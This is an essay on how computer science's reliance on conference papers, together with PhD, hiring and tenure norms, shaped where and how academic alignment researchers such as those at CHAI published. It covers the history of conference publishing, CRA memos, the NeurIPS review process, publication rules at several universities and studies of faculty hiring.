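# Doctoral and academic hiring requirements as a cause of alignment papers at machine learning conferences

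## Why conference papers are the main credential in computer science

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Until the mid-2010s, much of it appeared outside academic publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, issued technical reports, and many other people published research as forum posts on LessWrong and similar sites, without formal peer review. Then university groups took up the subject. The best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at UC Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. These groups submitted their papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three large annual peer-reviewed machine learning conferences (hereafter the ML conferences). Did academic career requirements lead researchers to submit alignment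 work there, and did those requirements change its content?

There is good reason to suspect that academic hiring requirements led CHAI to publish at machine learning conferences. Computer science departments judge doctoral students, job candidates and tenure-track professors mainly by their papers at selective conferences. Tenure-track professors are on probation, usually for five to seven years, and then either receive a permanent position or are dismissed. Conference papers acquired this role decades before CHAI existed. In its own reports, however, CHAI says it wanted to persuade mainstream AI researchers, who read conference papers. Both motives lead to the same venues, so the choice of venue alone cannot show which of them was at work.

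### How computing came to publish at conferences

In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish in journals, but computer scientists often publish in conference proceedings instead. Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, found that about 2.5 million of the 4.9 million publications in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, were in conference proceedings. This practice did not come from electrical engineering, computing's closest parent field, where only four of the 50 top-ranked publications in 2019 were proceedings, and two of those also counted as computer science.

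Bouma-Sims wrote the study as an undergraduate history thesis at North Carolina State University, using archives and interviews with eight professors, and found almost no earlier historical research on the question. In 1951, two American engineering societies held a joint conference on electronic computers and published its proceedings to serve as a permanent record. Few universities taught computing then. At the corresponding conference in 1961, almost all the authors worked for organisations such as IBM and the RAND Corporation, and Bouma-Sims suggests that industrial researchers cared less than academics about the prestige of a journal. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing researchers, was refereeing full papers for its national conference by 1964, and the joint conferences were doing the same by 1966. That year, W. Morven Gentleman and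 G. Sande presented a survey of the fast Fourier transform, then a new method. The paper has at least 112 scholarly citations, although no journal ever republished it.

Journals then fell behind the growth of the field. Before the ACM added specialised journals, authors waited more than a year for space in its monthly *Communications*. The ACM asked its members for advice on the problem in 1969 and launched the first of the new journals in 1975, whereas its special interest groups, small self-governing sections that each cover one subfield, could found a conference within a year or two. The IEEE Computer Society sold old proceedings by catalogue, so libraries could stock them. By the late 1980s reviewed conference papers circulated about as widely as journal articles, and from 1988 the dblp bibliography lists more conference papers than journal articles.

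Bouma-Sims concludes that computer scientists kept favouring conferences after the field had enough journals because of path dependence. This is the idea that earlier outcomes constrain later ones even when present conditions would favour something else. Researchers who entered the field around 1980 learned from their advisors that good work went to good conferences, and they taught their own students the same. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher in human-computer interaction, instead credits word processing and cheap printing, which made decent proceedings affordable in the 1980s. However, none of the eight interviewees mentioned this, and the IEEE group was already selling proceedings in 1973. Another explanation is that researchers wrote more papers than journals could print. Genetics was also young and fast-moving, but geneticists stayed with journals.

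This explains why the rule persisted more than how it arose, which is still explained by industrial authors and scarce journal pages. The interviews are also limited evidence, because all eight professors worked at state-funded American universities and were recalling events from some forty years before. Artificial intelligence may have changed later than the rest of computing. One interviewee recalled that a journal article in the field had once been worth perhaps two conference papers, and that the balance shifted during the 1980s. Even so, the rule was about thirty years old when CHAI's first students arrived. It wasn't designed with alignment in mind, and no alignment group could change it.

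### What the Computing Research Association told universities

Relying on conference papers caused friction when a tenure case reached people outside the department, who expected journal papers. Several of Bouma-Sims's interviewees who had become department heads described addressing this objection in advance. One always added a paragraph explaining how computing conferences differ from those in other fields.

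In August 1999 the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, approved a short memo by David Patterson of Berkeley, Lawrence Snyder of the University of Washington and Jeffrey Ullman of Stanford. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* argues that a committee that counts only journal articles ignores much of what a computer scientist achieves, which handicaps careers and indirectly harms the field.

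The memo's reasoning starts from a remark by Fred Brooks of the University of North Carolina. A natural scientist who discovers a fact has made a contribution, however small, but computer scientists mostly study things that people have made, and anyone can make something new. Novelty therefore proves little, and researchers must show that their creation is better, for example because it solves a problem in less time, handles a larger class of problems, or does something no earlier system could do. Experimental researchers show this by building and measuring, and for them the memo lists three advantages of conferences. A paper appears in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal. Four or five reviewers assess it, compared with two or three. The author also presents it in person to the people best able to criticise it. The disadvantages are tight page limits and little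 time to polish. The figures come from a 1994 National Research Council report that relied partly on informal surveys, so they reflect professional opinion in the early 1990s more than measurement.

Speed and an expert audience are reasons for anyone who wants to influence the field to prefer conferences, whether or not they have a career to make, so CHAI's stated motive deserves to be taken seriously. Brooks's test also suits some alignment questions better than others. An experiment can show that a new training method beats an old one, but there is no obvious rival to compare with an argument that some future machine might resist being switched off.

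Patterson, Snyder and Ullman asked committees to rely chiefly on letters from peers who knew the work, including any software or hardware that came out of it. They treated publication, whether at a conference or in a journal, as indirect evidence of impact, "useful, but not definitive", and did not want committees to count conference papers in place of journal articles.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) returned to the subject fifteen years later, so the counting of publications had evidently continued. Wright (2015), in *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion*, announced a memo by Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and Fred Schneider of Cornell, whose committee had worked on it for 18 months and interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units. According to the summary in *CRA Best Practice Memos*, hiring committees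 should judge a candidate on the top one or two publications, and tenure committees on the most important three to five, which can include systems and other artifacts. Reviews of young faculty should allow for good research that takes two or three years to produce results.

If departments followed this advice, a student could spend most of a doctorate on one hard alignment question without hurting their job prospects. But people usually give such advice in response to a practice they have seen and dislike, in this case rewarding researchers for publishing many papers.

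In the third memo, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, from July 2025, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) call rigorously reviewed conferences the primary publication venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", and no longer argue the point at length. They also warn against comparing researchers across subfields, because an entire PhD results in two or three papers in some areas, while in others a student may publish several a year. The same student could therefore look productive in one area and idle in another, which matters to anyone whose subject lies between a slow, theoretical field and a fast, experimental one. The memo lists other outputs worth credit, including books, open-source software, datasets, benchmarks, patents and "early dissemination". Forum posts are not on the list, though "early dissemination" might cover a paper that its author posts before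 review.

All three memos are advice. The CRA cannot hire or promote anyone, and a department may write its own formal requirements or have none. The memos document customary expectations that advisors and committees enforce without a written rule.

### One submission cycle

To earn the credential at NeurIPS 2026, researchers must first submit a complete paper, with its proofs or experiments, within a fixed page limit. The conference tracker myhuiban's *Conference Information* gives 4 May as the submission date. The paper may not be under review at another conference at the same time.

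Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. Reviewers are mostly researchers who publish at the same conferences. NeurIPS forbids them to share a submission with anyone, or with language models it has not approved, and to use the submission's ideas before they become public. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives a score. An area chair supervises the reviews for a batch of papers, a senior area chair supervises several area chairs, and the program chairs are responsible for the whole process.

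In summer, authors see their reviews and may write a rebuttal to correct misreadings and answer objections, often with additional experiments. NeurIPS (2026) clarified the timetable for this stage in its July newsletter. A good rebuttal can raise scores, though not always because it persuades the reviewers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that some reviewers raised their scores merely to end the discussion, then kept silent or remained critical when they talked privately with the area chair.

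Acceptance depends on more than the average review score. In 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disagreed about, and the program chairs often agreed with them. Some highly rated papers were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw after the rebuttal. Their authors could not reply, since another round would have added weeks to a schedule with a fixed end. The chairs reversed 11 other decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other papers. Reviewers also disagree often enough that luck plays some part.

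The tracker lists 24 September as the notification date for 2026. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris a few days later. The process takes seven months from deadline to conference, the same figure Patterson, Snyder and Ullman gave in 1999.

Most authors have their paper rejected, then revise it and submit it to the next conference. ICLR's deadline usually falls around the end of September and ICML's around the end of January, so a paper can go through NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in about a year. If it had a 24.5% chance each time, the average at NeurIPS in 2025, its chance of at least one acceptance in three attempts would be 1 − 0.755³, or about 57%. The real chance varies by paper, since strong papers get in sooner and weak ones may never get in. Still, a student cannot count on any single submission, so it is safer to submit several papers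 than to depend on one.

### Submission counts and acceptance rates

The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, an acceptance rate of 24.52%. Submissions had more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020, but the conference's chairs describe the rate as on par with earlier years. Handling the 2025 submissions required 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 papers per area chair and 108 per senior area chair. The conference's chairs admit that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people. They say that limited venue space played a negligible role in rejections.

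ICML and ICLR have accepted roughly a quarter to a third of submissions in recent years. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reports in *AI研究格局巨變* that the researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed the affiliations behind 5,356 papers accepted to ICLR 2026. CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, accepted a similar share in 2026, taking 4,089 of 16,092 submissions (about 25%), according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

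These rates are higher than those in the CRA's latest memo, which gives rates below 20% as an example of competitive conferences. The number of accepted papers probably matters more to a career than the acceptance rate. If submissions double and the rate stays the same, twice as many papers are accepted, while Amato and colleagues describe the growth of computing faculties over the same period as moderate. More candidates with accepted papers are competing for posts, and the number of posts has not kept pace. A single paper therefore probably distinguishes its author less than it did when CHAI opened.

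### Papers that count for less

Alignment researchers have had several quicker ways to publish than a conference paper from the start. One is the workshop paper, a short, lightly reviewed paper at an event attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its 2026 meeting, lets each one run its own call for papers, and suggested 29 August as the submission date, nearly four months after the main deadline. Workshops are good places to find collaborators and early criticism, but they count for little in hiring.

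A preprint is a paper that its authors post, usually on the repository arXiv, before peer review or without it. It establishes who had an idea first and reaches readers at once, but no reviewer has vouched for it. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reported that arXiv received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that from 1 October it limits each author to two submissions a month. The repository's managers blame AI tools, which have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. When anyone can produce a manuscript in a few days, a committee has more reason to look for acceptance at a selective conference.

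Machine learning researchers who publish in journals also want the conference audience, even though journals accept papers on a rolling schedule, which would seem to suit slow or awkward questions. NeurIPS (2026) has a track for presenting papers that journals have already accepted. For December 2026 it selected 88, of which 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The organisers say the track's purpose is visibility.

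These papers count as credentials only as long as the people who evaluate careers recognise them. In March 2026 the NeurIPS handbook barred submissions from institutions on a United States sanctions list, which includes 873 Chinese entities. NeurIPS apologised and changed the text within days. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had announced that it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative research outputs in its evaluations, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The association later reaffirmed the measure and set out its terms, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Papers from 2025 and earlier keep automatic recognition, and researchers may apply to have the national society for their discipline assess a 2026 paper.

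## What doctoral students are expected to publish

The professors who admit, supervise and examine doctoral students are the first to judge most academic alignment researchers' papers. They can require publication through a written rule or simply expect it. If Berkeley required conference papers for a doctorate, CHAI's doctoral students had to write them. Otherwise, they published because advisors or future employers wanted papers, or because they wanted readers.

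Russell teaches in Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, where a student can pass every written milestone without an accepted paper. Some other departments in the United States and Turkey require at least one.

### Getting in and finding an advisor

Applicants to UC Berkeley's EECS doctorate submit transcripts, letters of recommendation, a statement of purpose, a personal history statement and a CV, according to the university's *About the Program*. The university also requires a bachelor's degree and an average grade of at least B, but it does not ask for papers. Applicants who have papers will list them on the CV, and the admissions committee can decide how much weight to give them.

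People who want to enter the field act as though publications count heavily in PhD admissions. In a forum post recommending the PhD to future leaders of AI safety research, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan advise readers who plan to take a research job first to check whether it will let them publish and earn them a strong recommendation letter. One reader objected that getting into a top programme would mean spending an entire undergraduate degree on research. Neither the advice nor the objection shows how many admitted students had published.

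A new student then has to find an advisor. UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) gives students two semesters to do so, with a temporary advisor in the meantime, and anyone who cannot find a permanent one must leave the programme. The advisor supervises the research, decides when the thesis is ready and is the first person students should ask for money. After the first year, most funding comes through research appointments, and summer pay usually depends on the advisor. The handbook recommends starting the search early to make it easier to "retarget your research interests, if necessary". Well before any paper is due, a student who hopes to work on alignment therefore needs a professor willing to supervise the subject.

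A doctoral student's first paper may not address the student's own research question. Gleave and his co-authors consider it fine for new students to begin with other people's ideas, including projects unrelated to safety, and to move on to their own after a year or two. They write that junior students in many well-run laboratories first work closely with senior students or postdoctoral researchers.

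### Berkeley's written milestones

These are the steps for a computer science student in EECS.

| Milestone | When | What the student must show |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent advisor | End of semester 2 | A professor's agreement to supervise |
| Preliminary oral exam | By semester 3 | A grasp of one research area, in 50 to 60 minutes with two professors |
| Qualifying examination | Within 6 semesters by rule; usually by the end of year 4 | Expertise, and the ability to produce a dissertation |
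| Thesis proposal | With the qualifying examination, or by semester 10 | Progress so far and a plan likely to lead to a satisfactory dissertation |
| Dissertation talk | Final semester, before filing | The main results, in one hour |
| Dissertation | Normally semester 11 | Work that the dissertation committee approves |

Berkeley's qualifying examination does not require doctoral students to have published, though it would be the obvious place for such a rule. Four examiners, one of them from outside the department, question the student for about two hours. They look for "some evidence" of an ability to do research, which can come from a master's project or even a class project. They also accept that a third-year student may have only just begun the main project. Since 1975, only 6% of Berkeley's doctoral students have failed at the first attempt. The only publication requirement applies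 to examiners from outside Berkeley's Academic Senate, who must have published in the previous three years.

At the end, each student must submit the dissertation to the department's technical report series. This makes the work public, but a conference does not need to have accepted it.

Custom sets some expectations about publication. In *Things to Know About Quals*, an undated guide to the qualifying examination at Berkeley, Greenspun urges students to meet each examiner beforehand and ask what they expect, including whether they want a list of publications. Presumably some do, but one student's guide cannot show how many.

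The computer science faculty meet each November and April to review every student and identify those in difficulty, including students who have "been unable to make progress in research". UC Berkeley also makes continued funding depend on good progress, but does not define good progress in research. Most professors at the meeting work in other subfields and have not followed the student's project. An accepted paper is the quickest proof that someone competent has checked the work, so it probably helps the student, even though no rule mentions it.

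The 2024–25 handbook dates from about eight years after CHAI's founding, so it is weak evidence of the rules CHAI's first students faced. It does show that a leading department can award doctorates without requiring publications. A student there could graduate with one long, unpublished argument about future AI systems if the committee found it good enough.

### A dissertation made of papers

Students still have a reason to write papers, because papers can become thesis chapters. The computer science handbook at Brigham Young University in Utah allows chapters that contain a paper, chapters that contain a manuscript, and traditional chapters. It also explains how students who wrote a paper together can each use it in their theses.

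Three related papers, with an introduction and a conclusion, come close to being a dissertation. A student who works for years on one question and publishes nothing must still write the dissertation, and has less to show a future employer. This format favours questions that can be split into papers of about eight to ten pages, each with its own result.

### Departments that require accepted papers

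Elsewhere the expectation is a written rule. In July 2021, the computer engineering department at Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara decided that students must have at least one paper before defending their thesis, according to METU's *PhD Degree*. The student must be the primary author, which the advisor can confirm by letter. The paper must also come from the thesis research, so a student with a difficult thesis cannot substitute an easier paper on another topic.

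The Rochester Institute of Technology, a private university in New York State, also requires one paper but is stricter about where it appears. Under RIT's *Publication Requirement Policy* (2020), a doctoral student in computing must be the primary author of at least one "high-impact or equivalent" publication. The student or advisor explains in writing why the paper qualifies, and a committee and the programme's director decide. The committee keeps a list of top venues, with advice from the professors who supervise doctoral students. An unusual paper can qualify as "equivalent" if the committee agrees.

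Florida State University's *Exception to the PhD Student Publication Requirement* explains that, by default, only venues ranked B or higher by the Computing Research and Education Association (CORE) count toward the requirement. The three ML conferences easily meet that standard, as do many less selective ones. A student can ask the department to add a venue by naming it and giving reasons.

Idaho State University requires its computer science doctoral students to publish two journal papers, or one journal paper and two full conference papers, or four full conference papers. Two short papers can replace a full one. The venues must be international, peer-reviewed and reputable, but the rule doesn't limit their acceptance rates. Students who want to be sure of graduating have good reason to write several modest papers and avoid the most selective conferences.

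At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, a paper can also replace the oral qualifying exam. The university's *Procedures & Requirements for Graduation* excuses students who are first author of a paper in a peer-reviewed international journal or at a conference that accepts 40% of submissions or fewer.

These rules would constrain an alignment student more than Berkeley's do. A forum post would not meet Idaho State's peer-review requirement, and a student at RIT or Florida State would have to persuade a committee to accept one. But five departments are too few to show how common such rules are, and none of these rules applied to the students at CHAI.

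### What the advisor gains

In AI research at leading American universities, advisors are customarily co-authors of most or all of their students' papers, even those to which they contributed very little. This does the student almost no harm, because other researchers know the custom and assume that the student did most of the work on a paper by only a student and their advisor. Academics count papers, so co-authorship gives the advisor credit for a successful student and a reason to help the student publish.

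Gleave and colleagues call the incentives of advisors and students "reasonably aligned". Other academics judge advisors by how well their students do, so an advisor wants the student to publish well-recognised papers as first author, get a good research job and become known. Their post mainly presents the opinions of Adam Gleave, who did his PhD in machine learning at Berkeley.

Readers of the post were less confident. One listed several common objections to a PhD, including that advisors have little incentive to put effort into training students and often don't. Both accounts can be true, since an advisor who co-authors a paper benefits from it whether or not the student learned much by writing it. Gleave accepted that some laboratories put publishing above everything else, and advised applicants to question an advisor's current students before accepting an offer.

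Students and their advisors both want to produce work that other researchers will recognise, but this doesn't favour alignment over other subjects. An advisor who cares about alignment may encourage it for its own sake, while one who doesn't will mainly want to know whether a conference will accept the paper. Assistant professors have another reason to care about acceptance, because they need papers for their own tenure cases.

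### How long acceptance takes

Publishing also takes time from a degree of limited length. Suppose each submission independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, close to the current rate at NeurIPS, and there is a deadline every four months. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is 0.75^k, so the chance of acceptance within k attempts is 1 − 0.75^k.

| Attempts | Months from first deadline to latest | Chance of acceptance by then |
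|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 8 | 58% |
| 4 | 12 | 68% |
| 6 | 20 | 82% |
| 9 | 32 | 92% |

With a 25% chance of acceptance at each attempt, a paper needs four attempts on average. The fourth deadline comes 12 months after the first, and results arrive about four months later, so the average wait from first submission to acceptance is about 16 months. Nearly a third of papers have still not been accepted after four attempts.

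A thesis of three such papers requires 12 submissions on average. A student who waited for each acceptance before submitting the next paper would need four years of deadlines, which would leave too little of a five-year doctorate for the research. Students therefore have to start the next project while the last one is under review.

A student might spend the first year on courses, the preliminary exam and the search for an advisor, then finish one paper a year and first submit the papers at the end of years two, three and four. If decisions take four months, the papers get nine, six and three attempts before the end of year five. Their chances of acceptance are 92%, 82% and 58%. The student has a 44% chance of getting all three accepted and an 89% chance of getting at least two accepted. Berkeley's norm of 11 semesters adds half a year, which allows one more attempt for each paper and raises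 the chance of getting all three accepted to 56%.

If the same student starts instead with an alignment question that takes two years to produce a result, the first submission moves to the end of year three, and a second, ordinary paper follows at the end of year four. A third would not be ready until the five years are over. The chance of having two accepted papers falls from 89% to 48%, and the chance of having none rises from under 1% to about 8%. The 48% and 8% figures assume that the two-year project works. If it fails, the student has lost two of the four years available for research.

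At Berkeley this student could still graduate. The first result would arrive around the six-semester deadline for the qualifying examination, which allows early-stage work. If a department required one paper from a conference this selective, about one in 13 such students would still not have one at the end of year five. Joining other students' projects lowers the risk of having no paper, but METU and RIT count only papers on which the student is the primary author.

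The assumption of independence is too simple, and it overstates many papers' chances of acceptance. Suppose half of all papers have a 40% chance at each attempt and the other half have 10%. The average for a first submission is still 25%, but only 61% of papers get in within four attempts, and the mean number of attempts rises from 4 to 6.25. A paper that has failed four times probably belongs to the weaker half, and its chance at the next deadline is about 15%.

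Revision can improve a rejected paper's chances, since useful reviews help authors fix its problems. But they may have little time to revise, because ICLR's deadline comes only about a week after the NeurIPS decisions. Another group may also publish the same result before the paper is accepted. A student's papers also tend to succeed or fail together, because they share an author, an advisor and often a subject.

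The subject could matter most for alignment papers. A student can fix thin experiments by running more, but if reviewers think the question does not belong at a machine learning conference, different reviewers may well agree with them four months later. Resubmitting then raises the chance of acceptance much less than the formula predicts, and the student would do better to change the question.

### Students with permissive advisors

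Some students report little of this pressure. In the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues, Gleave recalled that he had "almost-complete control" over his time as a doctoral student and could explore in depth the areas he thought interesting and important. He wrote that his advisor wanted high-quality research and not just publications. According to the post, a student with a hands-off advisor has three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding to work on almost any topic, long enough to try two or more ambitious and risky agendas.

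An advisor with eight students can let one of them spend two years on a doubtful question because the other seven keep submitting papers. The student has only one career and so carries most of the risk.

Gleave's account shows that Berkeley's lack of a publication rule could mean real freedom in practice, but it is the recollection of one person who enjoyed the experience and was recommending it to others. Another commenter, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought everything depended on the advisor and had seen stress and poor mentoring badly harm many students. Students who control their own time still need to produce papers. The same post describes "publish or perish" as part of doctoral life and counts it as an advantage because it teaches students to write for other machine learning researchers.

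The post also warns that many students waste their freedom on "safe, incremental work". Some may lack better ideas or find it hard to work without structure. But the need to find a job afterwards may also push students towards safe work, even when their department has no publication rule and their advisor would allow something bolder.

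## What faculty hiring and tenure committees count

A Berkeley student can graduate without an accepted paper, but probably has little chance of becoming a professor at a research university. American departments hire tenure-track professors about once a year, and most of the people who choose among the candidates have never worked with them. Committees consider conference papers at several points in the search and the later tenure review, while companies use other criteria to hire students.

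### The faculty search

A search usually starts in autumn, when a department advertises a post. Candidates, who are finishing a doctorate or working as postdoctoral researchers, send a file with a CV, a list of publications, and statements about research and teaching. Three or more senior researchers send letters about each candidate, explaining which papers matter and what the candidate contributed to joint work. A committee of professors reads the files over the winter. Well-known departments can receive hundreds of files, so many get only a quick first reading. A professor from another subfield can judge the publication list faster than anything else in the file.

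The committee then invites a handful of candidates to visit, sometimes after video interviews. Each candidate meets professors one at a time and gives a job talk, a lecture of about an hour to the whole department. The talk normally presents two or three papers as parts of one research programme. Afterwards the professors compare the candidates, usually vote, and ask the dean to approve an offer.

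Candidates can describe forum posts in their research statements, and letter writers can praise those posts, but a committee member would have to read a post to judge its quality.

Posts are also scarce. According to *Computer Science Open Data*, a publicly editable dataset that its maintainers analysed in April 2022, 102 universities were hiring a total of about 250 new computer science professors a year, or two or three each across all subfields. A department that hires so few people will rarely advertise a post in alignment, so an alignment researcher mostly competes for posts in artificial intelligence or machine learning against people who work on more familiar subjects.

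### The tenure review

A professor seeking tenure submits a dossier with a CV, statements about research and teaching, and selected papers. Under Oregon State University's *EECS General Promotion and Tenure Manual* (2023), candidates submit their top three papers, which the school sends out for review. The candidate's department asks senior researchers at other universities for letters. Its tenured professors then vote, and the case usually goes on to a college or university committee, the dean and the provost.

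Swarthmore, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, sends its tenure committee the CRA memo by Amato and colleagues to prepare it for computing's reliance on conferences. Its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* describe conferences as "the typical premier peer-reviewed publication venue" for computer science, but note that venues and publication rates differ between subfields. The department relies on letters from experts in the candidate's subfield, and it wants a research programme that goes beyond the dissertation. It doesn't require a set number of papers, and it expects fewer than a research university would because its professors teach more.

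Research universities also avoid fixed numbers. Purdue University's *Computer Science Criteria* state that there are no fixed criteria, but that an assistant professor is unlikely to be promoted without research that shows promise of national distinction. Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science*, drafted in July 2015 and last edited in January 2022, describe top-tier conferences as a way for research to have the greatest intellectual impact. The number of publications alone doesn't measure significance, but it matters because professors often build impact through "sustained productivity". Talks, awards and grants count as evidence of impact, but not as substitutes for publications.

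Boston University also looks at the candidate's doctoral students. Its students typically take six or seven years to finish, so few graduate before their advisor's tenure case. The department therefore expects the more senior ones to already be publishing and presenting papers. An assistant professor there who lets a student spend three years on one difficult question risks weakening their own case as well as the student's. Russell had tenure long before CHAI opened, so he could be more patient than a junior colleague who supervised students there.

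Outside letters can help unusual work the most, because their writers can explain why the work matters. But letter writers are normally established professors, and few of them worked on alignment when CHAI opened. A department would probably have asked people in neighbouring fields such as reinforcement learning or robotics, who would most likely have seen the candidate's work at their own conferences.

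### What predicts where a candidate gets hired

Written guidelines describe what departments claim to value. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) estimates what their hiring choices depended on, using data on 2,659 professors who took their first assistant professorship between 1970 and 2011. All had trained and been hired within the 205 U.S. and Canadian departments that grant doctorates in computing.

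For each year, the researchers used a statistical model to rematch the people hired with the posts they had obtained. The model filled the posts one at a time, with prestigious departments more likely to choose early, and each candidate's chance of being chosen depended on their features. The researchers measured the model's error as the distance in the prestige ranking between each person's simulated and real departments. They added features one by one, each time choosing the one that reduced the error most.

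The gap in prestige between the candidate's doctoral department and the hiring department was the strongest predictor of placement, followed by the candidate's publication count. The rank of the hiring department also improved the predictions. Postdoctoral experience added little beyond the extra time it gives people to write papers. Adding gender did not significantly improve the predictions, but in the model a woman still needed about one more paper than an otherwise equivalent man, or about 10% more output, to get the same placement. These figures imply that a typical candidate at the time had about ten publications.

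This is good evidence that output mattered, but it has limits. Way and colleagues had no data on unsuccessful applicants, so they can explain which departments hired the successful candidates, but not how many papers it took to get a post. They adjusted for differences between subfields but gave every publication equal weight, including workshop papers, and they counted papers up to a year after the person started the job. A committee that cared only about a candidate's best two papers could produce the same pattern if people who write excellent papers also tend to write many. The sample excludes anyone who had left the field by 2011 and ends before CHAI existed.

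The prestige result is partly circular. The researchers ranked departments using the same hiring network, choosing the order in which the fewest people moved up, and in that order only 12% moved to a more prestigious department. However, the ranking agrees fairly well with the *U.S. News* reputation survey, so the hierarchy is not simply a product of their method.

CHAI's students had Berkeley's name on their CVs whatever they published. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) reports that graduates of Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford made up between 43% and 59% of the professors at the top 25 institutions in 2014. A Berkeley degree could have helped an alignment student with a short publication list, but many of their rivals for jobs at the best departments came from the same four universities.

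### The records of recent machine learning candidates

No one appears to have published a systematic count of the papers that new machine learning professors had when they were hired. The closest evidence is informal and comes from *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025), a Purdue researcher's preprint that examined 57 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who gave job talks at a top-30 department in 2024–25.

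To compare candidates from different subfields, Luo divided the number of professors in each subfield by the number of papers at its leading conferences from 2019 to 2023, splitting the count for professors who worked in several areas. Machine learning had about 1,717 professors and 22,851 papers, or 13 papers per professor over the five years. Algorithms and complexity had about 483 professors and 2,121 papers, or just over four per professor. Luo defines one paper at an ML conference as one "ICLR point", so a paper at a leading algorithms conference is worth about three.

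| Candidates' field | Median points, all papers | Median points, first-author papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Systems | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Theory | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| Interdisciplinary | 12.7 | 3.6 |
| All 57 | 14.0 | 5.5 |

Theorists list authors alphabetically, so for them the last column gives an equal share of each paper instead.

The median AI candidate had a score equal to about five first-author papers at the ML conferences. Six computer vision papers would give the same score, as would fewer than three papers at AAAI and IJCAI, the two general AI conferences on Luo's list. A student who finishes one paper a year from the second year to the fourth has three at most. Some of the 57 candidates were postdoctoral researchers, who had had longer to publish.

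All these people had already been shortlisted. Luo does not report who received offers or how they compared with rejected applicants, so five papers is not a threshold or a typical record for a new professor. The conversion is also rough, because its paper counts include work from company laboratories but its professor counts leave out company researchers. Companies publish heavily in machine learning, so the method probably makes an ML paper look easier to produce than it is. Luo warns against using the points as the sole criterion in faculty cases.

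### Output after hiring

A professor who spent two years on a slow question would look like a failure to a tenure committee that expected output to rise steadily. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) used 200,476 publications and the career histories of 2,453 computer science professors to test the common belief that researchers' output peaks early and then slowly declines. On average, output followed this pattern, peaking about five years after hiring, around the time of a tenure decision, then falling slowly for another five years before levelling off.

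The researchers could confidently identify this rise and decline in only about a fifth of individual careers, at prestigious and less prestigious departments alike. They examined 1,091 professors who had been in post for 10 to 25 years and tested whether two straight lines meeting at a turning point described each professor's publication record better than a single line. They also shifted some papers into neighbouring years to see whether the result held.

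A period of publishing little is common among people who stayed in the profession. But the data come only from professors who still held posts in 2011–12. They leave out people who had lost their jobs because of slow starts, so they don't show that committees forgave slow starts.

The same study found that professors at departments ten places higher in the prestige ranking published about 2.7 more papers in their first decade. Stronger departments may pick productive people, or may give them better students and more money. The average number of papers per professor per year also rose by roughly one each decade for 45 years. Blackburn and colleagues divided each paper among its authors and found that output per author fell between 1990 and 2012. Their data cover a wider group of authors, but larger teams would explain most of the difference between the two trends, because each person's name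 appears on more papers and each paper represents a smaller share of that person's work.

### Why departments want conference papers

Departments also compete for reputation. Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues (2017), in *Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment*, recorded how many citations the tenth most cited paper of each of 4,352 professors in 173 American doctoral programmes had received, a number they call t10. The median for senior professors was about 90. A measure combining the typical t10 in a programme with its number of well-cited professors had a correlation of 0.933 with the scores that department heads and graduate directors had given the programmes in surveys for *U.S. News*. Shi, Chanda and colleagues (2023), in *Scholar Ranking 2023*, repeated the analysis with 5,574 professors at 185 universities.

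This is not direct evidence about hiring, because the data are averages for whole departments and leave out assistant professors. It also doesn't show that citations create reputation, since researchers may be more likely to cite people at famous departments. Only 35% of those surveyed replied. However, the measure does reward having many cited papers over having one celebrated paper, since a professor with one celebrated paper and nine that nobody cites has a t10 of zero.

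CSRankings, a website run by Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ranks departments by their conference papers. For machine learning, it counts papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to the site's *FAQ*, each paper is worth one point, split equally among its authors, and a department receives the shares of its own professors. A paper by three students and one professor therefore earns the department a quarter of a point. Papers shorter than six pages, journal articles, preprints and forum posts do not count. Student authors' shares begin to count if they later become professors in the database, so a department that hires someone with many ML papers appears to gain credit for those as well.

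The site then combines the areas. If a department has c₁, c₂, …, cₙ points in n areas, its score is

((c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1))^(1/n).

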